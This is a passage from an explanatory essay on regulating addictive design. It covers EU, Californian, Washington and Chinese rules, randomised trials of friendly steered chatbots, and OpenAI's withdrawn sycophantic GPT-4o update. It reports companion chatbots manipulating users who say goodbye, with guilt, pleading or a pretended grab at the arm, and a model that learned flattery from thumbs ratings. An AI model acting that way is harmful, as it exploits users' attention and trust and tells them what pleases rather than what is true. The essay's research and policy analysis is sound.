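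Technology companies also object to overlapping laws. The industry association CCIA (2026) complained that the proposal duplicates existing EU rules, although the Commission had recently promised to reduce bureaucracy. TikTok had asked the Commission to exempt large platforms that already have to reduce risks under the Digital Services Act. Such an exemption would remove some duplication, but Article 17 would then not apply to the apps most people associate with addictive design.

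### Children and the KIDS Act

In September 2026, the Commission proposed a separate law on children's online safety, the KIDS Act. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act differ in scope but are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the part that creates legal duties. The Digital Fairness Act covers consumers of all ages, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it relies heavily on the KIDS Act and leaves age checks to it. According to the Chinese report, companies would have to offer adults the off switch.

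Treating children separately makes sense because a child's choice to leave a feature on is weaker evidence than an adult's that the user is better off with it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the Digital Services Act already recommend that platforms turn off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default, and keep notifications off during sleeping hours whatever the child chooses. They also advise against exposing minors to endless scrolling and other features aimed mainly at engagement.

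The European Parliament wanted to go further. According to *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*, it called for banning the most harmful addictive practices, turning other addictive features off by default for minors, and banning engagement-based recommendations to minors. The ban on recommendations resembles California's law, and it has the same weakness if it also stops a platform from learning a child's interests, such as the cello.

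Under the guidelines, a 17-year-old should find autoplay off when she opens an app. Once she turns 18, a new app could start with autoplay on under Article 17 and leave her to find the switch, even though she is no less tired late at night than she was a year earlier. The proposal does let regulators treat an adult as vulnerable because of her circumstances, but only if these are "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Ordinary tiredness probably wouldn't qualify, though many people watch for longer than they meant to when they are tired.

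The same gap affects advertising. The proposal would forbid businesses from using profiling to target advertisements at anyone they are reasonably certain is a minor, and the Digital Services Act already forbids this on platforms. These rules protect the fifteen-year-old who saw an advertisement for slimming tea after deleting a photograph. The impact assessment's preferred option also included a broader ban on personalised advertisements that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the article on profiling doesn't include it. A twenty-five-year-old woman who saw the same advertisement after deleting a photograph would have to rely on the general rules against unfair practices.

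### A streak that he likes and autoplay that she resents

Article 17 would require companies to offer a switch to both the man who is proud of his daily word game and the woman who stays up watching clips, because streaks and autoplay are both on the list. He enjoys the streak and approves of wanting to keep it, while she resents autoplay and wishes it didn't work on her.

The word "compulsive" could separate the two cases if it means use that continues against a person's own considered wish to stop. In that sense, her viewing is compulsive but his playing isn't. But "excessive" doesn't depend on what the person wants, so a regulator might decide that two hours of word games a night is too much even for someone who enjoys all of it. And since the duty covers features that *can* encourage either kind of use, the company must offer the switch regardless of what each user thinks of it.

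The text leaves users to decide which features they enjoy and which they resent. This is an advantage over a ban, because someone who enjoys a streak can keep it and someone who resents autoplay can turn it off, without an official judging whose reasons are better.

This works well only if people's use of the switch reflects their considered wishes. She might turn autoplay off at breakfast and back on at 11:20, when she is tired and the next clip looks good. A company that checked settings at midnight would report that she wanted autoplay. A regulator could instead have people make a binding choice in the morning, a method that Allcott and colleagues' test suggests. If most people turned a feature off under those conditions but left it on otherwise, that would be a good reason to turn it off by default.

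The switch also does not undo the effects the feature has already had. Someone who has spent six weeks getting used to the app may still reach for her phone at ten after autoplay is gone. Domínguez de Olazábal's list also omits the ranking, which the Commission named in the TikTok case. A viewer who has to tap for each new clip will still see the clips that the software predicts she will find hardest to leave.

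The word-game player will leave the streak on whether or not the company produced his approval along with his craving, so the switch can't show whether it did. That may be the right outcome, since any other would require the law to override his own judgment.

An off switch is harder to define for a chatbot than for autoplay. The draft reportedly covers AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to encourage people to keep talking. A viewer who turns off autoplay loses a little convenience, but someone who has talked to an affectionate chatbot every night for three months might feel that she was ending a friendship. The most attached users may therefore be the least willing to use the switch.

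## A trial of chatbots made to seek a relationship

Someone who grows attached to a chatbot may simply have found good company. To learn whether the chatbot's design caused the attachment, and whether the attachment does the user any good, researchers would have to give similar people friendlier or colder chatbots and follow them for weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 3,500 UK adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They tested whether wanting and liking separate in people who keep talking to a friendly chatbot, as Berridge had found they can in rats.

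### Five doses of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to make a chatbot friendlier. Written instructions are the simplest method, but users can undo them by asking for a different style. As a language model processes text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to push the model's replies in a chosen direction.

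Suppose the activations were only three numbers, (2, 5, −1), and the vector was (1, −2, 0.5). Adding the whole vector gives (3, 3, −0.5), adding half of it gives (2.5, 4, −0.75), and subtracting it gives (1, 7, −1.5). The rest of the model then computes its output from the altered numbers. Because the researchers can add any fraction of the vector, they can adjust its strength much as a pharmacologist adjusts a dose.

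To find a vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, the researchers assembled nearly 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies included jokes, claims of feelings or past experiences, and signs of personal interest in the user. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made these replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely. The researchers then chose five strengths for the vector: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves Llama's normal behavior unchanged.

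The steered model's behaviour barely shifted when simulated users asked it to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Its score on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking moved by less than a quarter of a point, compared with about four points for chatbots that relied on written instructions.

The vector that changed the model's friendliness also changed its sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 37 to 89 per cent over a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. People who got a friendlier chatbot therefore probably also got one that agreed with them more, and the trials can't separate the effects of the two.

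### Four weeks of conversation

In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five doses. They also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

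The table compares the friendly models (doses above zero) with the cold ones (doses below zero) in the four-week trial. All measures except health use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Friendly models compared with cold ones | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7 points higher on average | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Stable |
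| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with friendlier models |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with friendlier models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher at the end | Compared after adjusting for intentions at the start |
| Emotional and social health | No clear difference | Compared after adjusting for health at the start |

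The friendly models' lead in engagingness shrank because people found them less engaging over time and found the cold models more engaging. Ratings of the friendly models fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points between the first conversation and the twentieth, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per conversation, or nearly 4 points.

Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment in a way that didn't rely on self-reports. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them leave at once or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to the chatbot. (Some companion apps use goodbyes to keep people from leaving, but this study used them only as a measurement.) Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single session.

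However, goodbyes were a poor measure of the effect of friendliness. People said goodbye most often to moderately friendly models, but also fairly often to the coldest one, so there was no clear difference overall. Saying goodbye to the coldest model left 16 per cent of people feeling worse about it, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other models.

People's mood was slightly better after talking to the friendly chatbots, at 2.5 points higher than after talking to the cold ones, though this benefit also shrank over the month. They scored no better on the standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero, and the margin of error ruled out anything larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation either way.

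People who discussed their emotional lives with the chatbot for a month ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. This may be because the political conversations helped, since people who had emotional conversations were in about the same emotional health as those who had talked to the chatbot only once. But the comparison with people who talked to it once is weaker, because they were in a separate trial and participants weren't randomly assigned between the two.

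### The most appealing dose

Engagingness, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a friendliness dose of 0.5, and people liked the full dose less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a difficult childhood may put people off in a similar way.

Commercial chatbots are near the peak. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 was about as friendly as Llama at a dose of 0.28.

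Developers usually train chatbots on people's preferences in single conversations. A developer who compared the friendly and cold models that way would see an 11-point advantage in engagingness, but could not tell that it would fall to 4 points after twenty conversations. Even later ratings would favour the moderate dose, which also produces the most attachment. A company could therefore end up with the chatbot people get most attached to by giving them what they rate highly, without intending to make them attached.

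### How much of this is craving

The friendly chatbots became less exciting, which isn't worrying in itself. A couple married for ten years are probably less thrilled to see each other than they were in the first month, though they would be much sadder to part. Kirk and colleagues accept this, but point out that in a good relationship, people understand each other better and get more out of it as the excitement fades. People in the trial felt less understood as the weeks went by, and their health didn't improve.

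This is a fair distinction, though four weeks is a short time to see benefits. If someone made a new friend and spoke to her for ten minutes each weekday, his score on a depression questionnaire might not change in a month either. Participants also still felt more understood by the friendly models than by the cold ones, even as ratings for both declined.

The evidence that wanting grew is weaker. The main measure was a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which people rated every Friday. Agreement rose by about 2 points a week on average, and it rose 0.6 points a week faster with the full dose than with the unsteered model. Most of the rise came in the last week. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but on the last Friday it meant the end of the study. People may have been reacting to the conversations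 ending for good, even if they wanted them no more than they had two weeks earlier.

Participants also earned £12 an hour plus bonuses, and 93 per cent said they had enjoyed the study, so some may have been sad to lose a pleasant way of earning money. That could explain part of the general rise, but it can't easily explain why people with friendly chatbots were 6 points sadder, since everyone was on the same pay.

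A bigger problem is that sadness at parting isn't the same as wanting, which shows up in what a rat or a person does to get a reward. Participants were told when to talk and for roughly how long, so they couldn't reveal a craving by opening the chatbot at other times. Their intention to seek AI companionship is closer to wanting, but it is still only what they say they will do.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for the pattern in individuals by calculating whether each person's liking and sadness rose or fell over the month. For 23 per cent, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming. I don't think this figure means much on its own. Sadness rose for 68 per cent of people and liking fell for 41 per cent, so even if the two were unrelated, we would expect 28 per cent (0.68 × 0.41) to show both.

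The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly chatbot, about one extra person showed it, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold chatbot.

The trial gives good evidence that a design choice can make people somewhat more attached to a chatbot and more inclined to seek out others like it. Researchers can learn less by switching off a whole social media app. But a 6-point difference in sadness on a 100-point scale is some way short of a craving for the average person. A few people could have had strong cravings despite the small average difference, but the trial wasn't designed to find them.

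### What other trials found

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing evidence about behaviour. The field experiment randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a commercial chatbot platform based in Singapore, to a warm or a neutral persona for 18 days. Both personas used the same underlying model. People with the warm persona had 8 per cent more sessions and 24 per cent more exchanges than those with the neutral one, without being told to come back. Among users who had come to socialise, the warm persona increased later sessions by 49 per cent.

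The experiment shows that warmth brings people back, but not why. In their first session, people who had come to socialise exchanged more messages with the warm persona but didn't get significantly more files or completed tasks. A chat can be worthwhile without producing either, and the experiment measured use and output, not enjoyment or health.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that people who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. However, people chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more for that reason. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

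One result seems to contradict Kirk and colleagues. After adjusting for time spent, people assigned an "engaging" voice were less dependent than people who typed. But more of the text chatbot's messages were empathetic (47 per cent, against 43 per cent for the engaging voice), so the voice wasn't simply a friendlier version of the text. People also spent longer with the engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 with text. If the extra time made some people dependent, adjusting for time would hide that effect.

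Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to see whether people's preferences had shifted. People could choose AI, a human or both for talking about personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25 to 32 per cent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82 to 77 per cent. The share choosing AI rose by about 12 points among people assigned personal topics and did not rise among those assigned impersonal ones.

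This is an induced preference shift, but it may be a reasonable one, because someone who discovers that a chatbot is a good listener has a reason to go back to it. In shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to an AI for five minutes about an emotional experience found it more supportive than they had expected.

In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed people's views, with neutral and challenging ones (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more and more understood by it, and became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.5 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale),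 but they spent as much time with others and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

The evidence that chatbots benefit people is mixed. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students either texted a random fellow student, chatted to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence diary entry every day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the paired students had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. It also cites a six-week study in which a companion designed for wellness improved students' emotional and general wellbeing compared with students without it.

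Researchers can also measure benefit by taking the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations and they saw more people in person, but their emotional state was no better. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help. A chatbot can apparently displace human company even when it isn't made to seek a relationship.

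### Wanting that outlasts liking and benefit

Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests testing for engineered craving by checking whether a feature makes people want the product more over time without making them enjoy it more or benefit more from it.

The test doesn't flag most of the appetites that nobody should object to. A man who practises the piano every day may come to want it more while enjoying his scales less, but he passes because he is getting better. A reader who wants more Austen after each novel passes because she is enjoying herself. The test doesn't require liking to fall, because addiction can occur without that.

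A company that wanted to apply the test would need to measure three things that its usual records don't show very well:

| What to measure | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting | Minutes per session | Unprompted returns, urges between sessions, and what people would give up to keep access |
| Liking | A rating of the first conversation | Ratings by the same people over several months, including those who later leave |
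| Benefit | Whether people call the chatbot helpful | Loneliness, sleep and time with friends, compared with people who go without it |

Session length may be an especially poor guide to dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that feeling dependent was related to how often people used chatbots but not to how long their sessions were. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) found that people who became hooked didn't typically need more and more time. More often, they began using the chatbot for more things, such as emotional support as well as information.

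The company would also have to assign versions of the chatbot at random. If it only watched its existing users, it would find that the most attached were often lonely, but couldn't tell whether the chatbot had made them lonely or they had started using it because they already were. It could give some new users a moderely friendly chatbot and others a plainer one, let them use it as they liked, and ask a third group not to use one. It should look at the heaviest users in each group as well as the average, because a feature that had no effect on most people but gave one in fifty a strong craving would barely change the average.

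Ibrahim and colleagues' results show how the test could fail. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, so a company could say that liking had kept pace with wanting. But the chatbot also had a negative effect on how people felt about their friends, which the company would miss if it asked only about the chatbot.

The test also doesn't take into account whether the user wants to be attached. A widower might talk to a chatbot every evening, want to talk to it more each month, enjoy it no more than he did at first and be as lonely as before. If he knows all this and is still glad to be attached, his want would be an engineered craving under this test but his own under Frankfurt's.

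Finally, someone has to decide how long to wait for the benefits. If users were no better off after a month, the company could say that friendships take a year, and it might be right. But a company earning money from the attachment will always have a reason to wait longer, so it would be sensible to fix the date before the trial begins.

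## Companion apps that hold on to users who say goodbye

A researcher can learn whether a chatbot lets people leave just by saying goodbye and reading the reply, while learning whether it makes people crave it can take months. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 1,200 times on six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or emotional support.

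Most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. When a user says goodbye, the app has a chance to respond before they leave, which a video feed lacks because people close it without announcing it. The researchers found farewells in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent in two datasets from newer AI companions. People said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

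### How six apps answered

For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user. It exchanged four rounds of messages with each chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six kinds, though some replies fit more than one.

| Kind of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
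|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Hint of something missed | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Restraint | The chatbot pretends to grab the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% |

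PolyBuzz manipulated users in 59 per cent of its replies to goodbyes, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. These five average 37 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 43 per cent, but a later abstract from the HBS AI Institute (2026) gives "over one-third", which fits the counts for each app. The sixth app, Flourish, never manipulated users. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and at the time it sold no premium extras. One app is not enough to show that the business model made the difference, but Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

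Some of these replies may be part of role-play. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. Someone chatting with a possessive vampire may enjoy it when the character refuses to let him go. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether companies asked for such replies or the models picked them up in training.

### What kept people in the chat

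To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for fifteen minutes to Jessie, a chatbot the team built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from a fictional app and said whether they would consider giving up the app.

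| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something missed | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one did. The paper's best-known figure, that people sent up to 14 times more messages, is so high partly because hardly anyone responded to the neutral reply. The most effective manipulative reply added 82 seconds to the conversation.

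The hint worked by making people curious. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five replies, but not why they stayed longer, so angry people probably sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it. After Jessie pretended to grab one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back after 8 p.m.

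In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People who got it were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye (about 68 versus 51 on a 100-point scale), but they didn't expect to enjoy carrying on more than the others did.

The participants answered questions about whether continuing had seemed fun just after Jessie's reply, not whether the extra minute was fun, so their answers don't quite show that they didn't enjoy it. They also hadn't decided when to stop, so the hint didn't have to overcome anyone's wish to sleep.

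Guilt might work better on people who have talked to a chatbot for months. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their AI companion. These users may find "I need you" much harder to ignore than people who met Jessie 15 minutes earlier.

### A longer chat without a craving

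The three heavier tactics (restraint, neglect and pressure to answer) made people more inclined to give up the app, while the hint and "You're leaving already?" made no clear difference. The researchers didn't measure trust directly. Their closest measure was how manipulative each reply seemed, and people rated all five as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye.

De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot hints at something they might miss. But his own data suggest that people who read the hint did notice something manipulative about it, though not enough to want to leave the app. Noticing may still help, since the HBS AI Institute's abstract reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the app when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

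None of the experiments measured whether people wanted to talk to the chatbot the next day. A chatbot that begs people to stay may keep them for an extra 26 seconds but lose them the following week, which is nearly the opposite of creating a craving. Kirk and colleagues studied the slower process, in which people grow attached over several weeks. A chatbot could contribute to that attachment even if it let people leave as soon as they said goodbye.

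The slower process could also take up far more of a person's time. If the hint added 82 seconds every night, it would take up 41 minutes of a user's month. A craving that brought her back for an extra 15 minutes every other day would take up nearly four hours.

The two could be connected. A chatbot that ended every evening with an unfinished story might leave someone wondering about it the next day, as a television cliffhanger does. To test this, researchers would have to give some users hints every night for several weeks, give others plain goodbyes, and count how often each group came back unprompted.

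### Whether a product obstructs leaving

The audit suggests testing whether a product makes leaving harder than a plain goodbye would, once a user has shown that she wants to leave. The test works for ending a chat, cancelling a subscription or deleting an account.

The main advantage of this test is that the user has already said she wants to leave, so nobody has to infer her considered preferences from her viewing history or decide whether her tastes in January count for more than her tastes in June. The test also covers pressure as open as the mother's guilt trip, since "Please don't leave, I need you!" clearly obstructs leaving.

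Some delays are welcome, though. A student who types "bye" will be glad if the chatbot tells her she hasn't saved her essay. And if a man says goodbye after describing how he plans to kill himself, the chatbot should try to connect him with help before he goes. So the test also has to include whether the person would want the interruption, given what she was about to do.

The test misses any product that people never try to leave. For example, a woman who watches clips until 11:40 without trying to close the app has met no obstruction.

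### California's abandoned rule on rewards

California came close to regulating this conduct directly. As it stood in July 2025, the state's Senate Bill 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging more use. In *SB 243* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a chatbot that sends "I miss you" to someone who has gone quiet.

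The ban on encouraging more use would probably have covered every manipulative reply in the audit. It might also have covered a chatbot telling a lonely man to practise small talk with it every morning, even though the practice could do him good.

The digital-rights group EFF objected on free-speech grounds. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) quotes its argument that courts would apply their strictest test to a blanket restriction of this kind. EFF also doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify keeping chatbots from all users, including adults. This second point was somewhat persuasive in 2025, when there were few controlled trials. It is weaker against a narrow rule about farewells, because the case for letting people leave doesn't depend on whether they are addicted.

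A technology industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet argued that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot was too broad because it would cover general-purpose models. It asked whether a chatbot that ran a mock job interview would be meeting someone's "social needs". The committee answered that people form intense attachments to general-purpose chatbots too. The coalition also objected to the cost of audits and to letting individuals sue over what might be a trivial glitch. It didn't defend unpredictable rewards in its published arguments.

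By September, legislators had removed the rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, relies mostly on notices. A company must say that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and for referring suicidal users to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing certain sexual content.

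Many minors may never see that reminder, because the law requires it only after three hours of continuing conversation, and the committee had cited an average of about two hours a day for users of Character.ai. If a minor did see it and said goodbye, the law would not forbid the chatbot from replying that it would be lonely without them.

New York had already passed a law on companion chatbots, S-3008C, which also relies on reminders that the chatbot isn't human and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's law was the first to include protections tailored to minors.

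Reminding users that a companion is an AI does little to change how they handle farewells. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. The experiments with Jessie support her view, since many people were polite to Jessie even though the researchers had told everyone it was an AI companion.

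### Techniques that Washington forbids with minors

Washington State has gone further, at least for children. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) reports that the governor signed House Bill 2225 on 24 March 2026 and that individuals will be able to sue under it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon has also passed a law restricting manipulative engagement techniques, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

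The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a chatbot. It applies when a company knows that a user is under 18 or aims its chatbot at minors. The bill lists eight techniques, including excessive praise designed to foster attachment, romantic role-play, encouraging a child to keep secrets from her parents, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Another, which matches the farewells almost exactly, is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment because a user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete her account.

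"Please don't leave, I need you!" clearly falls under that item. "You're leaving already?" and the grab at the arm probably fall under the one on statements designed to discourage breaks. The hint, which kept people longest and put them off least, is the hardest to place, because a chatbot that says it has one more thing to tell the user isn't simulating distress. A court might still count it as discouraging a break, or treat the list as a set of examples and apply the general wording.

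An earlier version of the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* required companies to prohibit the techniques outright. The change to "reasonable measures" makes sense for software that composes a new reply each time, since no company can check every sentence in advance. It also lets a company argue that its measures were reasonable when a bad reply reaches a user.

### China's rules on dependence

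In December 2025, China published draft national rules for AI services that imitate people and interact emotionally with users. The draft prohibited providers from making dependence or the replacement of human company a design goal, and from obstructing users who wanted to leave. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as targeting addiction and other psychological harms, and noted that its impact would depend on whether it covered only companions or nearly all chatbots.

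Five Chinese government agencies issued the final measures on AI companion services on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), and the measures took effect on 15 July. Article 10 contains the design requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the growing risks of these services.

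### One bedtime under three kinds of rule

Lawmakers can forbid particular techniques, as Washington does, or design goals, as the Chinese draft did. They could also forbid particular effects on users. The European proposal on addictive features leans towards this, since it covers features that can encourage compulsive use.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old has spent the evening writing a story about a dragon with a companion chatbot, and types that she is going to bed. The chatbot might reply that it has just thought of the dragon's secret name, and ask if she wants to hear it. Or it might wish her good night, say that it enjoyed the story, and ask her to come back and tell it how her maths test went. Most parents would object only to the first reply, but none of the three rules reliably separates the two.

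| What the rule forbids | The secret name | The warm good night |
|---|---|---|
| Listed techniques | May escape, because the chatbot shows no distress | May break the rule, because it prompts her to return for companionship |
| A design goal of dependence | Escapes if the company aimed only at good stories | May break the rule if the company chose warmth to build attachment |
| Keeping people after a goodbye | Breaks the rule if it holds people longer than a plain goodbye | May break the rule if people stay to say thank you |

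With a list, engineers know what to look for and can test a chatbot against it before release. But a company could try two hundred farewells, discard those on the list, and use whichever of the rest kept people longest. Washington's list partly guards against this by referring to what a statement is "designed" to do, so the company's purpose matters as well as the words.

A rule about design goals can cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet. It works best when a company has written its goal down, for example in a memo asking for farewells that lengthen sessions, but it works badly when nobody had the goal. A company might train a chatbot to tell stories that users rate highly, get the secret name as a by-product, and truthfully say that it never aimed at dependence.

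A rule about effects applies whatever the company intended. A regulator could require an app to give a random tenth of its users a plain goodbye and report how much longer the other users stay. The company could get around this by letting the girl leave and sending the dragon's name as a notification at seven the next morning, so the regulator would have to count return visits as well. It would also need to allow for politeness, because a girl who types "thanks, night!" has stayed a few seconds longer without being trapped.

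It would be sensible to use the measurement to decide which replies to inspect, not as the rule itself. If one kind of farewell kept people for an extra minute or more, someone could read a sample and ask what users gained by staying. For example, the dragon's name might be a good one, but the chatbot could have shared it the next morning.

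## A chatbot trained on its users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Nobody at the company seems to have asked for flattery. The model learned it from training that rewarded, among other things, replies that users liked.

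OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people excessively and, worse, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How ratings can teach flattery

In the last stage of training, OpenAI gives a model a prompt, has it write replies, and scores them with several reward signals. These signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the chatbot's memory and added fresher data.

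OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose a user asks about her soggy cereal café. A frank reply, which warns that few people would pay for soggy cereal, gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.6 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

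| Weight on thumbs | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 36% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 42% | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If one change raises the weight on thumbs ratings from 30 to 36 per cent, training still favours the frank reply, but a second change of the same size raises the weight to 42 per cent and training then favours flattery. An engineer who tested either change separately would have found nothing wrong.

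Users press the feedback button just after reading a reply, long before anyone has tested a business idea such as selling soggy cereal. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" to make their answers look better without improving them.

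### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, and tested those with a small share of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version known internally as HH stood out: users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The company then ran what it calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and excessive in its praise.

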